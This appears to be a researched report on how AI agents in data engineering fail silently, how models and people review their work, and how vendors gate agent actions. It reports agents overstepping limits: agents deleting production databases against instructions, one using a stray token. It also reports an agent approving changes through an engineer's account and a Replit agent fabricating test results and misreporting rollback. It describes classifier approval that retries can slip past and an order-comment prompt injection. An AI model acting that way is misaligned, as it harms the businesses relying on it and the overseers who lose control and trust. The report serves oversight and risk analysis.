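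Missing data is another common problem. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) reports 91 confirmed silent failures in 15 scientific tools, most often because data or fields were missing. It traces 52 to the services' programming interfaces and 25 to the wrapper code that connects agents to them. The agent usually reported obvious failures, such as an unavailable service, but often said nothing when a result was incomplete. The researchers tested for problems they already suspected, so the count doesn't show how often ordinary requests fail.

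SilentGuard's equation can't detect every incomplete result. If the order system stopped recording orders on 20 March, all three counts would be too low, but they would still add up. The equation can also raise a false alarm if some orders have no status, because a database may leave them out of both the returned and the not-returned counts. SilentGuard also can't check a filter that the agent never sends. If the agent doesn't know that revenue should exclude returns, it will request all orders, and the order system will answer that request correctly.

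## Would a second model or a human reviewer catch what the agent misses?

An agent can't discover a missing business rule by testing its query again. A second reviewer could, but only one who would not have made the same mistake. Another language model is the quickest option. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) measured a median wait of one to five minutes before an AI product first reviewed an agent's change. Human reviewers take longer, and there is little evidence on how many of an agent's mistakes they find.

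### Two models grade the same work

Meng and colleagues tested whether a language model could replace the graders in their data-engineering benchmark. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had produced outputs for the 100 tasks, and GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored each output three times under the benchmark's grading rules. The regular graders are programs that run each output against a live database and compare the rows, while the two models only read text.

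| Data system | Tasks | Graded by running it | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MySQL | 20 | 85.1 | 87.7 | 91.8 |
| PySpark | 20 | 83.8 | 87.9 | 89.6 |
| PrestoSQL/Trino | 12 | 74.7 | 77.4 | 87.5 |
| FlinkSQL | 20 | 67.0 | 74.9 | 72.9 |
| HiveSQL | 28 | 65.0 | 81.3 | 82.4 |
| All | 100 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 84.4 |

Both models overrated the agent's work, most of all on HiveSQL, where the agent had done worst. Their scores were 16 to 17 points too high there, but only 3 to 7 points too high on MySQL. The FlinkSQL averages don't show that the models marked down some programs that worked and gave high scores to others that failed when run.

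The scores also changed between readings. The standard deviation of an output's three scores averaged 2.0 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 6.4 for GLM 5.2. In GLM 5.2's worst case it exceeded 55 points, so the highest and lowest scores were more than 95 points apart. On one criterion worth at most 5 points, the models awarded more than 13.

Both judges were unreliable even though they came from different companies than the agent's model. Meng and colleagues say this is because the judges didn't run anything, so they gave credit for checks the agent described without knowing whether the results were right. That is plausible, but the experiment had no judge with database access for comparison. The judges also gave scores instead of accepting or rejecting the work, so the experiment can't show how many wrong tables either model would have let through.

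### Reviewing one's own work

Models are poor at reviewing what they have just written. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) gave models the same errors either in their own output or in text from someone else. On average, the models failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they could correct in the other text. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) therefore recommends that the model review its work in a separate session, where the work is presented as if someone else had written it.

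*Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rated their own patches as more correct than identical patches that the researchers attributed to other models. However, *Style, Not Self* (2026) found that models mostly can't tell which of several programs they wrote, and the one clear preference for a model's own solutions disappeared in the paper's controlled tests. The two results are compatible if the bias comes from the label or the conversation rather than the code's style. In that case, reviewing the code in a fresh session without naming its author would remove much of the favouritism.

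Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared three arrangements: a model checking its own answers, those of a related model, and those of a model from another family. They used 37 models and nine sets of problems in mathematics, logic and general knowledge, but none in programming. They measured the benefit as

gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right.

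Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking answers from another model family. Stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to accept a wrong answer from themselves or another model in their family, but slightly less likely to accept one from a different family.

By the same measure, the terminal agents in Luo and colleagues' study gained about 20 points from checking their own work. Those agents could run their solutions, while the models in Lu and colleagues' study could only reconsider theirs. The tasks differ too much for a clean comparison, but being able to run the code may matter more than who made the reviewing model.

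When an AI product reviews an agent-written change, it is usually the same product that wrote the change. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb identified 248,641 agent-written pull requests that an AI product had reviewed by April 2026. The product that wrote the change also reviewed it in 84% of them, and a different product did in 18%, with some changes reviewed by both. One product can run several models, so these were not all cases of a model reviewing its own work.

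### Mistakes that different models share

Using another company's model as the reviewer has limited benefit because different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. The overlap was larger among more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Upgrading both the agent and the reviewer may therefore reduce the total number of mistakes, but both models may make a larger share of the remaining ones.

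Adding more reviewers soon stops helping if their errors overlap. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) calculated how many fully independent judges a panel of nine models was worth. The usual formula for *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r* is

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*).

The correlation on its labelling task was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 ÷ 4.13, or about 2.2, independent judges. With the same correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to at most 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items.

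A majority vote among models can be less accurate than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 gave the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote didn't show which model was right.

Programs show the same overlap. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 programming problems, then let groups of three programs vote on each output. The vote achieved 43% of the improvement that independent errors would have allowed, and only 27% when one model had written all three programs. Using different prompts made almost no difference. The programs' failures also overlapped more on unusual inputs, such as the largest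 value a problem permits. For the shop, an order with two payments is probably such an input, and the shop most needs a second opinion on those orders.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) identified some of these shared mistakes in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They repeated a well-known 1986 experiment in which human programmers independently wrote versions of a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, and the versions often failed on the same inputs. This time, coding agents from several makers wrote 48 versions. At least two versions failed together on 429 of a million test inputs, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Many versions computed the circle that passes through three points when the task required the smallest circle that contains them, which is not always the same. Other shared failures came from an ambiguous passage in the specification.

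Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group of three. The worst single version failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419 times. The vote eliminated mistakes that only one version made, however often that version made them, but it could not correct a mistake that two of the three shared.

Suppose the shop has three agents write the revenue query independently. If two count returned orders, a vote would select the wrong total of 90 for 3 March and discard the correct 60. It would be better to ask the accountants whenever the totals differ. If all three agents report 90, this check would miss the error, and their agreement is only weak evidence that 90 is right.

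### Giving the reviewer other information

A reviewer can also have different evidence from the author. The Bloomberg migration that Corchero and colleagues describe needed facts that were not in the source code, such as which Python version an application used in production. The system compared the libraries named in each program's code with those that production logs showed it loading. If a library appeared only in the code, the program might need it only for tests, or not at all. The team considers the logs essential for this kind of migration, but it ran no controlled comparison without them.

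For the shop, the equivalent might be the payment provider's daily totals, February's signed-off accounts or the finance department's definition of revenue. A second model that gets one of these and can query the database has a real chance of finding the returned orders. If it gets only the agent's code and summary, it has to guess what "revenue" means, just as the agent did.

### How well people check SQL

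*Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (Ipeirotis and Zheng, 2025) provides some of the most relevant evidence from human participants. In the study, 20 analysts and graduate students who knew SQL each received 12 questions about three databases. Half wrote their own queries, and the other half used a commercial tool in which GPT-4o wrote a query that they could read, edit and run.

| | GPT-4o wrote the query | Participant wrote the query |
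|---|---|---|
| Average time per question | 7.0 minutes | 10.5 minutes |
| Correct answers | 55 of 120 (46%) | 77 of 120 (64%) |
| Wrong answers that looked normal | 34 of 65 | 26 of 43 |
| Correct answers per hour | 4.6 | 4.2 |

People with the tool were faster, but they didn't catch enough of its mistakes to match the accuracy of those who wrote their own SQL. With so few participants, the 18-point accuracy gap could be due to chance (p = 0.08). It shrinks to 14 points if we exclude one session in which the tool kept timing out.

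One question asked how many authors were named Adam. Four of the ten people with the tool submitted a query that searched for "Adam" anywhere in the name, so it also counted Douglas Adams and others with that surname. The query ran without an error but gave 39 instead of 21. Anyone who looked at the list of names would have seen the problem, but the query returned only the count. Participants' positive remarks while working did not reliably predict a correct answer.

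People who wrote their own queries got more than a third of them wrong, and most of those errors were also silent. The four engineers who tried the *ArrivalBench* tasks also failed to catch wrong tables. A human reviewer therefore shouldn't be assumed to be right.

The study used GPT-4o, which is now an old model, and a current one would leave fewer mistakes to find. The participants also didn't know the data, so the experiment tested how well they read SQL, not whether they knew the business. An accountant at the shop might read SQL badly but still notice immediately that a daily total is too high.

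What a tool shows reviewers can affect their accuracy. Ipeirotis and Zheng cite an earlier experiment with 30 people on SQLucid, a tool that explains each part of a query in plain language and highlights the matching data. Its users completed 85% of their tasks correctly, compared with 56% and 67% for two other tools. *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?* (Sullivan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that its 16 participants trusted the model but varied widely in which debugging tasks they gave it, and some deliberately withheld context to keep it in a limited role.

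### How people review agents' changes

The larger studies cover general software, mostly in public repositories, and measure how much reviewing takes place instead of how many defects it finds.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular repositories. About 61% had no recorded review, agents alone reviewed 23%, and people helped review the other 16%. People may have read some changes without leaving a comment, so the true share with human review is probably higher.

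Projects seem to choose which changes to merge without review according to the type of change. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that, among projects that merge some changes without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests were merged unreviewed, compared with 41% of their restructured code and 25% of their bug fixes. For human authors, the figure was 8% to 14% for every type of change. The gap has been narrowing. Skipping review of tests is risky if passing those tests later becomes the reason to skip review of other changes, though it otherwise looks like a sensible way to save time.

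Evidence is mixed on how much effort reviewers spend on agents' changes. The same study found that projects merged agents' changes faster than human ones in every month. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found faster merges, and more comments, but the differences were negligible. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human code. A quick merge can therefore mean that the change was easy, the reviewer was careless or nobody reviewed it.

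*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) looks closely at one fintech start-up, Bashi AI, where Manji leads two other engineers and many coding agents. After the company introduced compulsory approval, the team merged 129 changes a week, up from 45, although other parts of its process changed at the same time. From 3 October 2026, all 263 changes to the main version of the code had an approval from an account other than the author's. But for 71 of them (27%), the only approval was submitted by an agent through Manji's account. In some of these cases the agent was passing on Manji's decision and in others it made the decision itself, but nobody had recorded which were which.

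At least one of the two engineers also used review agents. The agents read the code, ran the tests and drafted the review, and the engineer checked their findings and made the decision. This engineer described reading "a good part of the diff, but not every line" (the diff is the list of changed lines). On one day in October, an engineer approved eight related changes within ten minutes, each with a written review. The changes altered a total of 1,325 lines in 56 files. It would be hard to read that much code closely in ten minutes, though the engineer may have started earlier.

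Even so, the team's reviewers asked for changes on 5.2% of pull requests under the new rule, up from 2.7% before it. Both engineers told Manji that their reviews had helped when they tested a change against something outside the diff, such as real data or boundary values, and had added little when they only read the code. One of them ran a new test five times, and it failed three times even though it had passed in the automatic checks.

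The same engineer approved two changes on the condition that someone fix a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. The platform couldn't record the condition, and both changes went in without the fix. A reviewer can find a silent error and still fail to stop it. This evidence comes from two engineers at one start-up, so it can't establish how common any of this is, but their account shows why the number of approvals is a poor measure of how much people checked.

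### Rules that nobody wrote down

The best argument for human review is that some people know things that no document contains. In MotherDuck's *Why One-Shotting Doesn't Work for Real Data Engineering ft. Joseph Machado* (2026), Machado, a data engineer who has worked at LinkedIn and Netflix, still reads every line of AI-written code. He connects this to knowing the company, saying that "understanding the data model is understanding how the business works." This is one engineer's opinion on a database vendor's blog, but it fits Wu's experience that people noticed most of the silent failures thousands of tests missed.

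So the choice of person matters too. An engineer who has never spoken to the accountants may read every line of the query and still approve the wrong definition of revenue. No number of model reviewers can settle which definition is right, but the accountants could do it in seconds, without reading the query, if someone showed them order 1002 and asked whether its 30 belongs in the revenue for 3 March.

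### Which reviewer suits which error

Nobody appears to have tested all these reviewers on the same faulty pipelines, so the table below is a judgement based on separate studies.

| Error | Best first reviewer | Why others may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| The query names a column that doesn't exist | The database | A model or person reading the code may not know the current schema |
| The request excludes returns, but the code lacks the filter | A second model with the request and database access | A busy person may skim a long query |
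| A join counts an order twice | A program that compares totals before and after the join | The code runs and the total looks plausible |
| A repeated delivery adds revenue | A replay test | Code that removes some duplicates can look complete |
| The request doesn't define revenue | The person who uses the figure | Several models may choose the same wrong definition |
| The new table replaces one that another team needs | The other team, after a search for dependent reports | The code itself may be correct |

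A run stops at its first error, so that error needs little attention from reviewers. In Meng and colleagues' benchmark, 292 runs scored below 50, and about two-thirds of them raised at least one error. The other 102 finished without an error but left a wrong table. Reviewers should concentrate on runs like these if they want to find mistakes that the database hasn't already reported.

A company with hundreds of changes a week might let a second model decide which ones a person sees. This saves time, but the person won't see mistakes that both models make, because the second model won't flag them. Manji warns of the same problem on a smaller scale, since a person who checks only a review agent's findings may miss whatever the agent missed. The person should therefore also examine a random sample of the changes the second model approved, and compare their results with a source that neither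 model used.

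## What approval rules do platforms and companies apply when agents change production?

A reviewer can stop an agent's mistake only if they see the change before it takes effect, and whether they do depends partly on the product and its settings. Google's agent leaves every pipeline run to a person. Snowflake's agent asks before it writes to a table, unless the user chooses otherwise. Databricks now lets an AI classifier approve most of its agent's actions by default.

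### When the agents ask

Google's Data Engineering Agent writes pipelines for BigQuery, the company's data warehouse. According to Google Cloud's *Use the Data Engineering Agent to build and modify data pipelines*, the agent still could not execute a pipeline in November 2026, so a person had to review it and then run or schedule it. In BigQuery's pipeline editor, the user accepts the agent's draft by clicking "Apply". In Dataform, Google's tool for managing SQL code, the agent edits the files in the user's workspace directly. Either way, nothing ensures that the person who starts the pipeline has read it. An engineer could schedule the revenue pipeline to run every night after only glancing at the draft.

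Genie Code, Databricks' agent, builds and runs pipelines, notebooks and dashboards. It works with the permissions of the person using it, so it can write to any table that person can. According to Databricks' *Navigate Genie Code*, new users start in "Auto-approve" mode, in which a classifier compares each action with the user's request and approves or blocks it. Users can switch to "Ask first" and approve each tool themselves. Switching doesn't reset earlier choices for individual tools, so someone who once clicked "Always allow" for a tool will presumably not be asked about it again.

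Databricks' *Use Genie Code for pipeline development* describes a stricter rule for the pipeline editor, where the agent asks before it runs code or updates a pipeline. The user can allow the action once, for the current conversation, or always. Databricks published both descriptions side by side in late November 2026. The stricter one may be out of date, or it may apply only to users who have chosen "Ask first". A company that relies on being asked should check the setting in its own workspaces. This includes companies with medical records, because Microsoft, which offers Databricks on Azure, made Genie Code's agent mode available by default in May 2026 for workspaces with controls for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law.

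Snowflake's *Security best practices for CoCo CLI* says that the command-line version of its agent, CoCo, runs SQL queries that only read data without asking, but needs the user's approval for commands that insert, update, delete or create something. Snowflake's *Permission modes* describes two alternatives in the desktop version. "Bypass" approves nearly everything. "Auto" allows reading tables and editing workspace files without approval, while a language model checks everything else and asks the user about actions that look risky. Auto is a recent preview feature that users have to turn on. In May 2026, Snowflake listed only the default mode and Bypass.

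The desktop setting applies to every project on the user's computer. If an engineer turns on Bypass for an experiment and forgets to turn it off, the agent can also change the revenue pipeline without asking. Administrators can block Bypass for the whole organisation, and the command-line version has a setting that requires approval for SQL writes even in Bypass.

| | Google's agent | Genie Code | CoCo |
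|---|---|---|---|
| Default for new users | A person runs the pipeline | A classifier approves or blocks actions | A person approves writes |
| Can users turn off the questions? | Only for the agent's plan | Yes | Yes, unless an administrator prevents it |
| When nobody is present | The agent can't start a run | The classifier decides | The agent waits at any action that needs approval |
| Permissions that apply | Those of the user or service account that runs the pipeline | The user's | Those of the user's Snowflake role |

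These rules cover only the vendors' own agents, but engineers may also connect a general coding agent, such as Claude Code, to the same platform. Databricks' *September 2026* (2026) announced central settings for the models and tools that such agents use, along with a log of their activity. These features help a company see what an agent did, which is different from approving it beforehand.

### What the classifier checks

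Suppose an engineer at the shop owns the revenue table and asks Genie Code to update it. Under Databricks' rules, the classifier should decide as follows:

| Proposed action | Expected decision |
|---|---|
| Read the orders and payments | Approve |
| Write revenue that wrongly includes returned orders | Approve |
| Delete an old revenue table that the engineer asked it to delete | Approve |
| Delete a customer table that the engineer never mentioned | Block |
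| Deploy the pipeline to production without a request to do so | Block |
| Change who has access to the table | Block |

The second row is a silent failure. The faulty query reads the right tables and writes to the right one, so it looks like what the engineer requested. The classifier checks whether an action is within the scope of the request, so a query that defines revenue incorrectly would pass this check.

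A person who approves the same action might notice the missing filter, but only by reading the query. The engineer is deciding whether the agent may run the query, and can sensibly say yes before knowing whether the result will be right. Approving actions therefore doesn't replace reviewing the finished table, and mainly protects the shop's other tables.

Both companies warn that their classifiers can make mistakes, but neither gives an error rate. Databricks advises against using Auto-approve with production data, yet Auto-approve is the default and the approval menu labels it "Recommended", so new users working with production data must change the setting to follow this advice.

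The two classifiers also respond differently to a suspicious action. CoCo asks the user, and does the same if its classifier crashes or takes too long. Genie Code blocks the action and gives the agent the reason, so the agent can try something narrower. This avoids interrupting the user and works well if the first attempt was merely too broad, but each new attempt is another chance for the classifier to approve something it should have blocked.

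There is a reasonable case for asking for approval less often. An engineer who approves a hundred harmless queries may not read the next one, just as Monperrus's go-aheads involved hardly any checking. If CoCo asks only about unusual actions, its users may take each question more seriously, but Snowflake's documentation has no figures on whether they do.

### Runs with nobody present

Genie Code can also run on a schedule, with nobody there to answer questions. Databricks keeps Auto-approve on for all scheduled runs, and users can't turn it off. In August 2026, Databricks (2026) released a beta feature that lets Genie Code run as one step of a job in Lakeflow, its system for running pipelines automatically. The agent can read the results of earlier steps and call tools. According to Databricks' *Genie Code task for jobs*, approval is automatic for these runs too.

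Users can't require approval for a scheduled agent's actions, which is hard to reconcile with Databricks' advice to keep Auto-approve off for production data. A company that follows the advice literally can't let a scheduled agent work on production data at all. A more practical reading might allow an agent that only reads last night's revenue and reports anything unusual, since a person can still decide what to do about it. But an agent that corrects the revenue table at 3 a.m. would be changing production data without approval, which Databricks warns against.

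For overnight work, Snowflake instead advises users to keep the default mode, even though the agent will stall if it reaches an action that needs approval. A stalled job is easy to notice, and the shop would find its revenue table late rather than wrong.

To avoid stalls, users can run a new automation once while they are present and approve the tools it needs. Later runs then proceed without further approval. For SQL, Snowflake says that an approval covers only the statement the user saw, so a different statement needs a new one. This limit is sensible, but the same statement can have a different effect on a later run. For example, a command that adds all new orders to the revenue total may be correct when the user approves it, but it will count an order twice if that order arrives twice.

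When an agent runs unattended, there is also nobody to notice instructions hidden in the data. Snowflake warns that any web page, file or tool output an agent reads can contain such instructions. For example, a customer could write an order comment telling an AI system to send the customer list to an outside address. In the default mode, the user would see the request and could reject it, while in Bypass mode the request would normally go ahead. Snowflake has a separate filter for such text, but Auto mode doesn't turn it on, and only an account administrator can.

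### Launch claims and documented behaviour

Vendors' announcements suggest more independence than their products have. heise's *Databricks presents Genie Code* reported Databricks' claim that Genie Code would monitor pipelines, sort out failures and investigate anomalies before a person had to step in, but the background agents for this work were not available at launch.

In June 2026, Databricks announced a separate product for it, Genie ZeroOps, and promised to put data operations "on autopilot". As Aslam, Kats and colleagues, in *Introducing Genie ZeroOps*, describe it, the product handles a failure in four steps:

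1. It detects the failure from logs or from measures of data quality, which can reveal problems that cause no error message.
2. It traces the cause through a record of which tables feed which others.
3. It writes a fix.
4. It runs the fix on a clone of the production data, cut off from other systems, and waits for a person to approve it.

Nothing reaches production before that approval. The product was due to enter private preview within weeks of the announcement. In November, Databricks' *Genie* still described it as a system that "proposes fixes", so the "autopilot" handles the investigation and a person decides whether to apply the fix.

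That person may not review the change carefully. Databricks' product demonstration *Genie ZeroOps* shows a fix delivered as a pull request that the user can create with one click. Databricks also promised a conference demonstration in which an engineer would repair a broken revenue dashboard in two minutes, and told users they only had to "review and accept".

Two minutes may be enough to check a renamed column, but it is probably too little for a case like the outdated exchange rates, where the cause was several tables away from the dashboard. The system that wrote the fix also gives the engineer the explanation of the failure, so a wrong diagnosis could make the wrong fix look convincing. Testing on cloned data guards against a fix that crashes or damages a table. But a clone contains the data as it was at one moment, so a successful run on it is another snapshot test unless someone also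 replays late and repeated records.

Snowflake's marketing similarly differs from its documentation. *More than an AI copilot* (Perry, October 2026), written for the company, presents five stages towards "autonomous data engineering", while the documentation recommends that agents working overnight stop when they need permission.

### Agents in development, fixed code in production

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, supports running agents in production but also offers a way to keep them out of it. AWS's *Agentic Data Operations Platform (ADOP)* presents a sample design, with code, in which agents write pipelines but don't run them in live use. It works like this:

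1. An engineer describes a new data source and the tables it should feed. The agent examines the data and proposes quality rules.
2. In a development environment, agents write the transformation code, the quality checks, the schedule and the access rules.
3. Engineers review all of this.
4. Release software copies the approved files to a test environment and then to production.
5. Production runs the files without calling a language model.

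In AWS's example, an engineer asks the agent to load staff attendance records every night. The engineer specifies that records with the same employee and check-in time are duplicates, and that neither field may be empty. The agent doesn't have to guess these rules, which removes one common source of silent errors.

The design has clear advantages over running an agent as a step in a nightly job. Production runs the code that the engineers reviewed, whereas an agent may solve the same task differently each time, as the large gaps between repeated attempts in Meng and colleagues' benchmark show. Because no language model runs in production, an instruction hidden in a customer's comment can't redirect one. Credentials are also safer because the agents see only references to passwords and keys.

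But code that stays the same between runs can repeat the same error every night. The scripts in *ArrivalBench* also stayed the same once the agents had written them, and many still counted repeated records twice. If the engineers approve a revenue query that includes returns, this design will produce the wrong revenue every time it runs.

Nearly everything therefore depends on the review in step 3. AWS calls it mandatory and describes the agents' output as a draft that may contain plausible but incorrect logic. The reviewers have a lot to read. The agents also write the quality checks, so a check may pass because it is based on the same misunderstanding as the code.

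AWS also has the agents work from schemas, row counts and column statistics instead of raw production data. This protects customers' personal details, but it could make it harder for an agent to work out that "R" in a status column means a returned order.

AWS suggests starting with one unimportant data source and two or three engineers, then measuring how often reviewers accept the agents' work at the first attempt. A high rate would be encouraging, but it could also result from hurried reviews. AWS says, without giving figures, that teams using the design add later sources much faster. It allows companies to call a model in production if they need to, so "agents in dev" is the default rather than a strict rule.

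### What data teams say they do

Two surveys from the winter of 2025–26 show how data teams use AI. dbt Labs' *2026 State of Analytics Engineering Report* (2026) draws on responses from 363 people, of whom 73% were practitioners and the rest managers or executives. Among respondents, 72% prioritized AI-assisted coding, but only 24% prioritized AI-assisted pipeline management, which includes testing and monitoring. Meanwhile, 71% worried about incorrect or invented data reaching the people who use it.

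dbt Labs concludes that companies are speeding up the writing of code faster than they are improving their controls. That may be true, but the company sells tools for testing and managing data, so the conclusion suits its business. The 24% figure is also weaker evidence than it looks. A team that relies on ordinary data tests and human reviewers might give AI-assisted testing a low priority and still have good controls.

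The press release *New dbt Labs Report Finds AI-driven Acceleration is Outpacing Trust and Governance* (Green, 2026) quotes a dbt Labs director as saying that practitioners now generate most of their analytics code with AI. The 72% figure can't establish that, since a team can prioritize AI-assisted coding and still write most of its code by hand.

The Practical Data Community's *2026 State of Data Engineering Survey* (2026) had no vendor sponsor and received 1,101 responses. It recruited people through a newsletter community and LinkedIn, which probably attracted more enthusiastic and experienced engineers than a random sample would. Among respondents, 82% used AI tools at least daily, but only 9.9% said that AI was part of most workflows in their organisation. Asked where AI helped most, about 82% chose writing code, 29% chose debugging pipelines and 11% chose governance or quality checks.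 They could choose only two areas, so the 11% doesn't measure how many use AI for checks at all.

Neither survey reports how often a person reviews an agent's change before it reaches production. Both also predate Genie Code's job step and CoCo's Auto mode, so they don't cover how teams use those features.

The surveys do reveal that unclear ownership is a practical obstacle to approval rules. In dbt Labs' survey, 41% named unclear ownership of data as a problem, and in the larger survey, 51% said it made designing their tables difficult. A rule that the owner must approve every change to the revenue table is of little use if nobody knows who the owner is. The larger survey also found that 59% felt pressure to move fast, which may discourage careful reviews.

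The customer stories that vendors publish contain little about oversight. *What’s new in Genie Code at Data + AI Summit 2026* (Powell, Oshri and Hutchins, 2026) quotes a consultant at the engineering company Bosch who runs at least 15 Genie Code conversations in parallel every day, and an engineer at the manufacturer Danfoss whose team went from raw data to a deployed machine-learning model in 90 minutes. In the quotations, neither customer mentions who reviewed the results. Someone running 15 conversations at once has less time to read each query and a reason to prefer automatic approval.

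The companies that describe their practice in more detail mostly keep people involved. Careem's engineers see an agent's new table after four automatic checks, and the owners of Spotify's pipelines tested an agent's changes by hand. Atlassian deliberately cut back on reading migrated code line by line, but it could compare the new code's responses with the old system's. A new revenue table would have no earlier version to compare with.

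An agent at Bashi AI could approve changes through Manji's account, which removed some human decisions even though no rule called for it. The shop could avoid this by requiring a named accountant to approve any change to the definition of revenue, and by giving its agents no access to that person's account.

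## How do permissions, data branches and rollback limit the damage?

An approval rule helps only if the agent's action goes through a step where someone is asked to approve it. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses, without anyone being asked to approve the deletion.

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes how the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production data. The agent was working in staging, a separate environment for testing, when it ran into a login problem and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It needed an API token, which is a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave access to everything in the company's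 account at Railway, its hosting provider. The agent sent one command, which deleted the volume containing both the production data and its backups in nine seconds.

Crane published this account the next day. At that point, the newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. Customers were arriving to pick up cars, and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

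Railway's Abdelwahab wrote within days that the company had recovered the database and that the customer had "all their data" (*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*), and Tom's Hardware reported the same. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), which was machine-written from news reports, still lists "significant data loss". The lasting damage was probably the outage of more than a day and the manual work, with little or no permanent data loss.

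PocketOS could not have counted on this. Railway keeps offsite "disaster backups" for all customers, but the deletion made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. After another customer lost a volume on 13 April, a Railway employee replied in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that a deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. The 48-hour undo period applied only to deletions made by hand in the dashboard.

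Crane also published the agent's "confession", which said it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model will produce a plausible explanation for almost any log. But the agent's written instructions prohibited destructive actions, and it carried out the deletion anyway. Crane concludes that such instructions can't be the only protection, and that the systems the agent calls have to enforce the limits.

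### Why deletions make the news and wrong totals don't

PocketOS lost an application database, the kind that stores live bookings, in an accident that involved no data pipeline. A data-engineering agent can cause the same accident because it also works with tokens, storage and a test environment that resembles production.

Alexey Grigorev, who runs the data-engineering school DataTalks.Club, lost the database behind its course platform in a similar way. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, he blames a command that an agent ran in Terraform, a tool that creates and destroys cloud systems from a written description. According to Fortune (2026), a setup mistake on a new laptop had made the automation misidentify which systems were real. Tom's Hardware adds that the recovery snapshots disappeared too, and that the agent, Claude Code, had earlier advised against putting two websites on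 shared infrastructure. Grigorev recovered the data with Amazon's help. He teaches Terraform, according to Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, so inexperience doesn't explain the accident.

This still happens with newer models. In July 2026, the Russian security site SecurityLab reported that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production environment for a test one and destroyed its database. Backups restored only part of the data.

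In an earlier case, from July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a production database even though the user had repeatedly told it to change nothing. According to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* entry, the agent also reportedly fabricated test results and data, and wrongly claimed that a rollback was impossible. Fortune (2025) quotes the user as saying they regretted believing the agent. The fabricated test results were less obvious than the deletion and might never have become public without it.

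Collections of incidents overrepresent failures that people notice quickly, such as a deleted database that stops a business within minutes. A revenue table that wrongly counts returned orders as sales may look normal for months, and a company that eventually finds the error has little reason to announce it. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 487 public records of AI agent failures and vulnerabilities. Of these, 92 were failures that involved no attacker, and 87 of those did real harm. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) similarly found, in 547 confirmed failures from GitHub, that the most consequential ones happened during ordinary tasks. Neither collection can show how often agents fail, because neither counts successful runs.

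The registry also allows a comparison of harm by level of autonomy, but it is not strong evidence for approval gates. Among generative systems that acted, 54% of the records for fully autonomous agents involved real harm, compared with 8% for agents that needed approval. The approval group has only 25 records, and 23 of them are security researchers' demonstrations or disclosures, which rarely harm anyone. Kumar and colleagues, whose employer sells agent security, say they can't identify an effect of autonomy from the data. They also point out that controls that work are seldom reported.

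Silent failures can last for weeks before anyone finds them. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) classified 19 of 36 public AI measurement failures as silent, and the median time to detection across all 36 was 72 hours. In the personal-assistant system that Wu studied, silent failures lasted between 13 hours and 60 days. Both samples leave out failures nobody has found yet, so the real delays are probably longer.

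### What the agent can reach

Each link in the PocketOS accident suggests a control that doesn't depend on the agent's judgement.

| What happened at PocketOS | Control | The shop's version |
|---|---|---|
| The agent found a token that was meant for another job | Give the agent its own credentials and keep all others out of its environment | The agent can't open the engineer's password files |
| A token for domains could delete storage | Limit each credential to the task | The agent reads orders and payments and writes to draft tables |
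| One command deleted the volume immediately | Withhold the right to delete, and delay deletions | Only an administrator can delete a table, with two days to undo it |
| The backups were in the same volume | Keep backups under a separate account | The agent has no access to the nightly copy |

Crane and Railway disagree about the second row. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab says that tokens could be limited to one workspace, project or environment, but that the page for creating them didn't make the choice obvious. Both could be partly right, because those scopes restrict where a token works, while Crane also wanted to restrict what it can do. A token limited to the staging environment would probably have prevented the accident, but one for the whole project might not have, even if it was meant only for editing domains.

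Railway has since fixed the problem in the third row. According to its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), deletions through the API now take effect after 48 hours, as they already did in the dashboard. Railway also delays deleting backups. For agents, it recommends a separate connection with short-lived tokens, a fixed set of tools and access only to projects the user selects. Abdelwahab says this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue, which is too strong. The agent in April ignored the safer routes because a more powerful token was on the same machine, and another agent could do the same.

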